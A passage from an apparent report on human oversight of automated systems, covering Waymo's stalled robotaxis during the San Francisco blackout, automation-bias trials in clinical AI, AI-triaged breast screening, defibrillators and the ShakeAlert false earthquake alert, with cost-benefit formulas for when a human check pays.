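Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took longer to take control if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and if the alert was only visual or there was none. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of earlier takeovers suggests that practice helps, but also that laboratory averages underestimate how long a driver would need if their first real takeover came after months of uneventful trips.

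Drivers who take over quickly from an automated vehicle may still respond poorly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally responded worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably again after the automation switched off.

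Given these figures, Uber's one-second delay could help only an operator who had already seen the danger. The figures do not apply directly to a control room, where staff read messages and maps instead of steering. But a flood forecaster who has not been following a river also needs time to work out what is happening before judging the software's proposal, and there is none if the alarm arrives at the deadline.

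### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars have no backup driver, and people are out of the loop for most of a trip. Remote assistants answer when a car's software sends a question, and the software can reject their advice. The assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously.

One such question concerned dark traffic lights. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a person a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the confirmation requests became backlogged.

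On an ordinary day, the cars send requests for help for mostly unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry in one street or roadworks in another. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem. In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals had failed by noon, but requests did not rise well above normal until about 5 p.m. The filing does not explain the delay. The sun set at about that time, which may have made the junctions harder for the software to interpret, and traffic was getting worse.

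Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. By 11 p.m. its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, so this is not the number of stranded cars, although some later accounts reported it as more than 1,500 stranded robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals.

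A request for confirmation is level 5 on the ten-level scale, which means the machine does not carry out its proposal without an answer. This default is sensible when doing nothing is safe, but a car stopped in a traffic lane affects everyone behind it, so each unanswered request made the emergency slightly worse.

### What the emergency services met

The city's records come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the police, fire and emergency management departments. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day. While handling them, they also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

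Fire department records identify three incidents in which a Waymo car got in the way of emergency crews. When the first unit reached the substation fire that caused the outage, at 2:20 p.m., firefighters had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. This was well before the surge in requests, when Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals. Later, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had been dispatched at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Shortly afterwards, another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first messaged the companies to avoid the area.

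According to the SFMTA filing, the city keeps these records to run its services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and the cars' effect is hard to separate from the outage's. The records show how long the ambulance was delayed but not how this affected the patient. They do establish that a private company's shortage of remote staff took up public dispatchers' and firefighters' time on a day when both had far more work than usual.

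Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline during another activation of the city's emergency centre. The calls lasted a total of 38 minutes and did not get an effective response. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the software's rule for requesting confirmation created the work that the operation could not handle.

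### Why a shared pool of staff runs out

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That span of control, roughly 43 cars per person, works because few cars need help at once. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that its assistants answer within "a matter of seconds" on average and that the software resolves most questions before they reply.

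Suppose cars send N requests a minute, each request takes S seconds to answer, and K staff are available. The staff can answer 60 × K ÷ S requests a minute. Hardly any cars wait while N is well below that rate, but once N exceeds it, the queue grows until requests fall or more staff arrive. Waymo treats its request rate as a trade secret, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

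| | Normal day | Power cut | Power cut, harder questions | Power cut, fewer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a minute (N) | 12 | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| Seconds per answer (S) | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Staff available (K) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers possible a minute | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Requests waiting after 20 minutes | Almost none | 300 | 500 | Almost none |
| Wait for the next car | Almost none | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | Almost none |

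On the normal day the staff are busy only 40% of the time, so a manager might reasonably conclude there are too many of them. During the power cut, requests rise less than fourfold, but the wait goes from almost nothing to ten minutes. If each picture also takes longer to judge because the junction is dark and crowded, the wait reaches 25 minutes, and keeping up would take 23 people instead of ten. Recovery is also slow. If power returned after 20 minutes in the second column and requests fell back to 12 a minute, the staff would need about another 17 minutes to clear the 300 waiting cars.

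The model is too pessimistic about waiting cars, which don't send further requests and may solve the problem themselves, but too optimistic in treating the cars as independent. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival could leave the car at the front of a jam until last. The same calculation applies to a pilot supervising several drones, or to any control room that receives alarms from every sensor at once during a storm.

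An emergency service that wants human approval in a disaster therefore has to plan for the peak number of requests, not the average. It can keep staff in reserve, make each request quicker to answer, or reduce the number of requests.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests its cars make. It can now mark a region as blacked out, giving the cars more context so they can cross junctions with dark signals with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so managers can act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). It declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for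 Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company also would not commit at the hearing to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software.

Waymo responded to the breakdown in human approval by requiring less of it. That may well be right, but there is little public evidence. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually handle dark signals well, but Waymo has not said how many involved a remote assistant, or how often an assistant stopped a car from making a mistake. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much safety the checks added. Assistants also make mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software can reject bad advice, but that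 did not prevent the error.

### Control beyond the car

In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) apply meaningful human control to road traffic. They argue for an integrated approach that involves drivers, occupants, vehicle systems and public authorities. On this view, an attentive backup driver or remote operator is only one part of that control.

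Both cases support them. In Tempe, engineers who knew about the braking delay relied on an operator who got no signal when it began. In San Francisco, the cars' caution reflected one human reason, avoiding a collision at the junction, but not another, keeping the street clear for an ambulance. The dispatchers best understood the need to clear the street, but they could reach the cars only through a telephone queue. More remote assistants would have shortened the queue but given the dispatchers no control of their own.

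California's newest rules give public authorities some of that control. The California DMV announced them on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions take effect at once and others later. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. The rules also set qualifications and training for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised vehicles, and let the state limit fleet size for safety reasons.

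The rules vary elsewhere. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no US federal standards for remote assistance, and all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

California's two time limits address the hotline and the missing channel to the fleet, but neither covers a car's own request for help. The California DMV explains in its statement of reasons that the emergency-zone rule requires a company to issue a direction, but a car that is boxed in or waiting for a remote answer may be unable to follow it. San Francisco has asked the state to also require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet and are tested in exercises with the city's responders.

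## Clinical AI: from a doctor's check to machines that decide

Most of what investigators know about supervision in Iraq and Tempe comes from single disasters. Medicine has better evidence because hospitals, and more recently ambulance dispatch centres, test new tools in randomised trials. Clinical tools also span nearly the whole range of human control. A radiologist can ignore a program's suggestion. In Swedish breast screening, a program has decided how many radiologists look at an image. A public defibrillator decides by itself whether a shock can be given.

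### Advice a doctor can reject

Much clinical AI only gives advice. That puts it around level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests one answer and a person decides. This protects patients only if doctors notice wrong suggestions, and researchers can test whether they do by deliberately giving them some.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

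| Radiologists' experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled images. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without a real AI, and made them wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. No patient depended on the answers. Because every image came with a suggestion, the table doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done without one. The experiment shows that wrong advice can badly mislead specialists, but not how often that happens in a clinic.

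A later eye-tracking study, which Sánchez also reviews, did include reading without AI, and it tested the opposite error, in which the AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The group was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a missing prompt may be harder to guard against than a wrong one, because the reader has no prompt to reject.

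Experience seems to protect people from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. With so few readers, the contrast with the mammography results could be chance, but a service shouldn't assume that AI errors won't mislead its senior staff.

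Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which may be harder to check than a mark on an image. Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

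Assessors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with faulty advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The unaltered-advice group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the faulty-advice group. The faulty-advice group still got sound recommendations for half its cases, so the harm in the other half was probably greater than these averages suggest. Because all the physicians had the training and access to advice, the trial can't show whether training helps or whether bad advice is worse than none.

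Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose answers again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The traffic light gave the physicians a second opinion from outside the system that had made the mistake, which the Patriot crews lacked. Its reliability depends on how often the different models make the same mistakes.

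Doctors' ability to check a machine may also weaken as they get used to it. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%. The study did not randomise patients, so a change in who came for examination could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a doctor's check becomes less useful as doctors come to depend on the AI.

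### One radiologist or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reading catches extra cancers but takes up the time of specialists, who are in short supply in many countries. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists saw the score from the start but had to read the image before turning on the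 marks, which gave them a chance to form their own view first.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gave the final results and added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. These are the closest measure of what screening missed, though some are fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen at the time.

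| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The group also had 11 fewer interval cancers, but that difference is well within chance, even though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which rules out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial had set out to do. The trial wasn't designed to measure deaths from breast cancer, and some of the extra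 cancers found at screening may never have harmed the women who had them.

Radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman. They were instructed to recall the examinations with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. They were using their own judgement rather than simply following the score, and Hernström and colleagues credit that judgement with keeping false alarms down.

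However, the program chose the number of readers without a person's approval, and only 7.2% of the examinations got a score of 10. People therefore kept strict control over recalls, but their only control over the allocation of staff was setting the threshold beforehand. MASAI comes closer than most research to testing how much human checking is enough, because it compared two arrangements on real patients and followed them for at least two years. But it also gave the radiologists scores and marks that the control group lacked, so it can't isolate the effect of removing the second reader.

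In a Spanish study, software alone cleared the mammograms it classed as low risk, and radiologists read only the rest, about a third of the examinations, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The study's abstract, on the French site cancer.fr, reports that workload fell by 63.6% and that cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, and the study failed its test of keeping them within an acceptable limit. The higher overall detection rate doesn't show whether the software wrongly cleared some of the women whose images no person read, which would take the kind of follow-up that MASAI completed to establish.

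### Eye diagnosis without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, long before a patient has symptoms. Screening catches the damage while treatment can still save sight, but many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Unless the pictures are too poor to use, the software then either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year.

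The authorisation was based on a trial of 900 people with diabetes, which Sánchez summarises. The software detected 87.2% of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, meeting targets the FDA had agreed beforehand. The lead investigator, Michael Abràmoff, had founded the company that makes the device, so the preset targets and the outside centre that established the correct diagnoses are important safeguards.

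Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. At those rates, the software would refer 174 of the 200 and miss 26. It would also refer about 74 people who don't have the disease. A specialist sees everyone it refers and can correct those 74 mistakes, though each of those patients makes an unnecessary trip. Nobody reviews the 26 missed cases, so the next chance to detect them is the following year's test. That delay is tolerable only because the disease usually develops over years.

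Someone also has to answer for those 26. The company took out malpractice insurance for the device's diagnoses, and the American Medical Association has since adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its errors. This partly meets the condition Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because the people who understand the software best have also accepted responsibility for it.

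### The defibrillator on the wall

An automated external defibrillator, usually used by someone with no medical training, reads the heart's signal through two pads on the patient's chest and decides in seconds which rhythm is present. In many cardiac arrests the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood. An electric shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm return, but it doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity. Many of these devices use conventional signal processing that SAPEA wouldn't count as AI, but this matters little for human control.

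The two common types differ only in the last step.

| Step | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the collapse and attach the pads | Rescuer | Rescuer |
| Analyse the heart rhythm | Device | Device |
| Decide whether a shock is allowed | Device | Device |
| Make sure nobody is touching the patient | Rescuer | Rescuer, during a spoken warning |
| Give the shock | Rescuer presses a button | Device |

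The semi-automatic device resembles level 5 in that a person approves the action, but the rescuer doesn't approve the diagnosis. If the device finds no rhythm that needs a shock, the button does nothing, so the rescuer can't override the device. The rescuer controls when the shock is given. This split leaves each decision to whichever has the better information, since a person can see whether someone is holding the patient's hand and the device can't.

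A fully automatic defibrillator delivers the shock without anyone pressing a button. In a small 2005 study by Monsieurs and colleagues, untrained nursing students used fully automatic and semi-automatic defibrillators on manikins and made fewer safety errors with the fully automatic one. The European Resuscitation Council noted in its 2010 guidelines that no data from real patients showed whether this would hold in practice. Still, the study compared the same task at two levels of human control, which SAPEA could not find for crisis applications, and the result went against the assumption that a human step makes a system safer.

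It was reasonable to let a machine decide partly because the task is narrow. The device decides only whether to shock a person who has collapsed and isn't breathing normally. The rescuer checks for both signs before attaching the pads. The rule is also easy to test, because specialists have labelled hospital recordings of thousands of people's heart rhythms. In 1997 the American Heart Association set performance goals for such tests. A device should recognise more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation, and withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that don't need one. The goals are stricter about unnecessary shocks than about missed ones, partly because the device will analyse the rhythm again a couple of minutes later.

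Waiting is also dangerous. Without chest compressions, the chance of surviving ventricular fibrillation falls by roughly 7% to 10% with each minute before the shock. Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) studied casinos, where security officers carried defibrillators and cameras recorded when people collapsed. Among people whose collapse somebody witnessed, 74% survived if the first shock came within three minutes and 49% if it came later. A larger trial in 2004 trained groups of volunteers in resuscitation and gave some groups defibrillators as well. Among people with cardiac arrest, 30 of 128 survived to leave hospital where volunteers had defibrillators, compared with 15 of 107 where volunteers had only the training.

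The same device can do worse in a different place. Chan and colleagues (2010) studied 11,695 cardiac arrests in American hospitals and found that 16.3% of patients survived when staff used an automated defibrillator, compared with 19.3% when they didn't. More than four in five of these patients had a rhythm that a shock can't treat, so stopping chest compressions for the analysis brought them no benefit. The comparison wasn't randomised, and sicker patients may explain part of the gap. But a machine's decision has to be better than what would have happened without it, and that differs between a hospital ward, where staff can read a heart trace themselves, and a railway station, where usually nobody can.

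### Control before, during and after

No doctor checks the defibrillator's individual decisions, but people still seem to control it. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) offer a way to describe that control in *Meaningful human control over AI for health?* They reviewed the literature systematically and concluded that health care did not yet have a robust concept of meaningful human control. They propose a broader one with three strands: enabling control, exercising it and evaluating it.

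For a defibrillator, enabling control would include testing the algorithm, approving the device and teaching people when to attach the pads. The rescuer exercises control by keeping others clear and pressing the button. Specialists evaluate it afterwards by downloading the recording and checking whether the device read the rhythm correctly. A hospital that only requires a doctor's signature on each AI recommendation has provided for exercising control but may have neglected enabling and evaluating it. The scheme is a way of organising the question, and Hille, Hummel and Braun did not test whether services that follow it harm fewer patients.

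Even in the second strand, a signature is not enough. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that whoever oversees the machine must be competent and judge independently of its conclusion.

### What a check costs

An obvious response to all these planted errors is to require a competent doctor to check every decision. The main objection is that checking can do more harm than it prevents. A check is worth requiring when

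p × c × H > D + E

where p is the probability that the machine is wrong, c is the probability that the checker notices and corrects it, and H is the harm that the correction avoids. On the other side, D is the average harm from waiting for the check, and E is the average harm from correct decisions that the checker wrongly overturns.

Suppose a defibrillator misses 10% of patients who need a shock, about the worst performance that the American Heart Association's goal allows. If it gets them right on a second analysis two minutes later, its misses delay shocks by an average of 0.2 minutes per patient. A remote doctor who caught every miss but took one minute to confirm each decision would prevent that delay but make every patient wait a minute. The doctor might also prevent a few unnecessary shocks, but the wait would harm patients who needed one. D takes another form for the eye test. Waiting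 a week for a specialist to review the photographs wouldn't make anyone's disease much worse, but if the clinic had no specialist to do it, some patients would go unscreened.

E isn't always small either. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of what the model got right, but the trial didn't establish why. Written cases also leave out the work of getting the story from a frightened patient.

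The objection is strong for the defibrillator because specialists have measured p on a large library of heart rhythms. Where nobody has measured p, the formula does not justify removing the doctor. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been free to reject any alert, but because they saw the alerts one patient at a time, they could not see the missed cases or the overall rate of false alarms.

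## Earthquake alerts sent without human approval

Delay is even more harmful for an earthquake alert than for a defibrillator, because people may get only a few seconds of warning. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, therefore sends alerts without human approval. The Washington Times (2025) reports that ShakeAlert had sent more than 170 alerts since 2019 before its first false alarm on 4 December 2025. That morning, an alert warned people to take cover from a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened.

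### From the first waves to the phone

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves travel faster and do little damage. S waves follow at very roughly 3.5 kilometres a second and shake much harder. Electronic signals travel faster than both, so once seismometers near the source detect the P waves, a warning can reach people further away before the S waves do.

ShakeAlert's quickest detection program, EPIC, looks for P waves at several stations at once. It derives from an older program, ElarmS, which issues an alert only when at least four suitably placed stations have each supplied at least 0.2 seconds of data, according to *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019). The software estimates the earthquake's location, its magnitude and the area where people will feel it. It then sends a message to phone apps, Google,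 the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts and other partners, and revises its estimates as data arrive from more stations.

When an earthquake struck Highland Park, Los Angeles, in August 2024, detection and processing took four and a half seconds and delivery took one, according to the *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (California's Office of Emergency Services, 2026). Earthquakes at sea take longer to detect because the P waves must first reach land. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, studied a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024. The EPIC algorithm produced its first estimate after 15 seconds and put the magnitude at only 5.6. Even so, people could have had between 5 and 55 seconds before potentially damaging shaking, depending on where they were.

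The table shows how a human check would affect the warning. It assumes an alert 5.5 seconds after the earthquake starts, as in Highland Park, and a seismologist who needs 20 seconds to review the data and approve the alert. Twenty seconds is fast, since some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took longer just to take back control of a car.

| Distance from the epicentre | Warning without a check | Warning after a 20-second check |
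|---|---|---|
| 20 km | Almost none | None |
| 50 km | 9 seconds | None |
| 100 km | 23 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 200 km | 52 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 290 km | 77 seconds | 57 seconds |

Waiting for human approval would leave people near the epicentre, who face the strongest shaking, with no warning. People 290 km away would still get almost a minute, but they need it least because a moderate earthquake is barely noticeable at that distance.

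### How much of ShakeAlert is AI

Little or none of ShakeAlert is AI in the sense that SAPEA uses. Lux and colleagues name three main algorithms. EPIC treats the earthquake as a single point. FinDer compares the pattern of strong shaking with stored patterns for faults of different lengths. GFAST-PGD estimates magnitude from how far the ground has moved, as measured by satellite-positioning stations. These algorithms use seismologists' formulas, templates and thresholds, not neural networks trained on examples. The AI Incident Database nevertheless records the Nevada alert as an AI incident, *Incident 1303*.

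The difference matters most after a failure. USGS explained in less than six weeks what had gone wrong at each of the five seismometers involved. If the system had used a neural network, engineers might have found it harder to explain why those five signals together looked like an earthquake.

### The earthquake that never happened

The alert went out at 8:06 a.m. and placed the earthquake near Dayton, close to Carson City. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles (290 km) away, received phone alerts with instructions to drop, cover and hold on. Phones also sounded around Sacramento and in eastern California. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California* reported that it was unclear how many phones had received the alert. USGS soon deleted the earthquake from its website and announced that no earthquake had occurred.

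USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) gives a preliminary explanation. ShakeAlert's processing centre treated false readings from five seismometers as one earthquake. Three of the readings came from a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. A fourth seismometer was broken, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

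*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) had earlier reported preliminary findings that a faulty power system at one Nevada station contributed to the false alert. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps operate ShakeAlert, said the station had disrupted data transmission and that the alert system should have discarded the bad data.

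A rule that requires four stations gives little protection against one fault that affects several of them, though it protects well against four separate faults. Suppose each station has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. If the faults are independent, the chance that four particular stations are all wrong is one in a trillion. If a single fault with the same one-in-1,000 chance corrupts three of them together, only one more false reading is needed, and the chance rises to one in a million. The two Patriot batteries were a poor check on each other for the same reason.

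Faulty stations are also common. Cal OES estimates that about 30% of California's stations need some maintenance each month, from a software update to a new cable. Stricter filtering delays every real alert, because the system has to wait for more stations. Not every bad reading is harmful, either. Lux and colleagues found that in the Cape Mendocino earthquake, a false trigger at one station happened to keep the estimated location accurate.

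Given time, a person would probably have caught the Nevada error, since police near the supposed epicentre had felt nothing and working stations nearby would have shown no shaking. But ShakeAlert involves people only after it has sent an alert, which puts it at level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts and then informs a person. KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* quotes a USGS geophysicist, Yaareb Altaweel, as saying that the on-duty seismologist had immediately corrected exaggerated magnitudes in the past. ShakeAlert's *Event Review Files* likewise describe human review of messages about earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or more before USGS posts them on its earthquake website.

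Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, said, "Nobody dropped the ball." That is fair to the staff on duty, who had no decision to make. But people had earlier decided how many stations must agree, which Nevada data to use and what the filters should reject.

On 10 December, members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) asked USGS why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards existed and whether it would add more, how it was working with local emergency managers, and what criteria trigger a public alert. The January explanation covers the first question in detail and the second only in outline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to federal staff cuts, while the Department of the Interior called the cause "purely technical". The January explanation lists only technical faults, but a shortage of maintenance staff could still have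 contributed to them.

Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the false alert. In January, USGS was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers, while keeping alerts extremely fast. Two months later, its automated detection system reported several non-existent earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 in Northern California, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). No phones received an alert because public alerts start at magnitude 4.5, so the episode doesn't show whether the safeguards for phone alerts have improved. USGS and Nevada's seismologists now plan to extend ShakeAlert to the state. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) reports that they will ask Congress for construction money in the 2028 budget year.

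### When a check would pay

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, meaning the average result over many cases. Their method combines how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and what right and wrong decisions are worth. The same approach can compare an automatic earthquake alert with one that a person checks first. It needs six quantities:

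- p is the chance that a detection is real. (In the medical formula, p was the chance that the machine was wrong.)
- B0 is the benefit of acting at once on a real earthquake.
- Bt is the benefit of acting after a check that takes time t.
- m is the share of real earthquakes that the checker wrongly rejects.
- d is the share of false detections that the checker catches.
- C is the cost of acting on a false detection.

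Acting automatically is worth pB0 − (1 − p)C on average. Acting after a check is worth p(1 − m)Bt − (1 − p)(1 − d)C, because the checker loses some real alerts and stops some false ones. Subtracting the second from the first shows that automatic action is better when

p(B0 − (1 − m)Bt) > (1 − p)dC

The left side is the benefit lost when the check delays alerts or wrongly rejects them, and the right side is the harm avoided when it stops false ones.

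By December 2025, ShakeAlert had sent about 170 true alerts and one false one. If a human checker catches every false alert (d = 1) but uses up all the warning time (Bt = 0), the condition becomes 170 × B0 > C. The check is therefore worthwhile only if one false alert does more harm than about 170 average true alerts do good. The fright and few minutes of confusion from a false alert are unlikely to be that harmful.

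But one false alert is very little evidence of how often they happen. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 30 to one in several thousand, and the break-even point changes with the rate. Even at one in 30, the harm from a false alert would have to be about 30 times the average benefit to reach that point.

The result also depends on distance. Suppose a 20-second check leaves people in the Bay Area with 90% of the benefit, and the checker wrongly rejects 2% of real earthquakes. The check then preserves 88% of the benefit and is worthwhile if a false alert does more than about 20 times as much harm as the average correct alert does good. Software could do the check instead of a person. It could warn people near the epicentre at once and wait for more stations to confirm the earthquake before alerting distant cities, although some people far from a very large earthquake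 would then lose time they needed.

### Phones, trains and gas

ShakeAlert messages also trigger equipment. Transport authorities slow or stop trains in response, according to Eos. Cal OES is paying for equipment at seven fire stations that can open the engine-bay doors before shaking jams them, and plans pilot projects that could close valves, start backup power or warn air traffic controllers. Opening a door needlessly does almost no harm, so there is no reason to wait for approval. For other actions, the table applies the formula using the 170-to-one record and assuming a checker who catches every false alert. The shares in the middle column are invented for illustration.

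| Action | Share of the benefit left after a check | A check pays if a false alert costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Phone alarm 50 km from the epicentre | 0% | 170 times the average benefit |
| Emergency braking of a fast train | 30% | 119 times |
| Phone alarm 290 km from the epicentre | 88% | 20 times |
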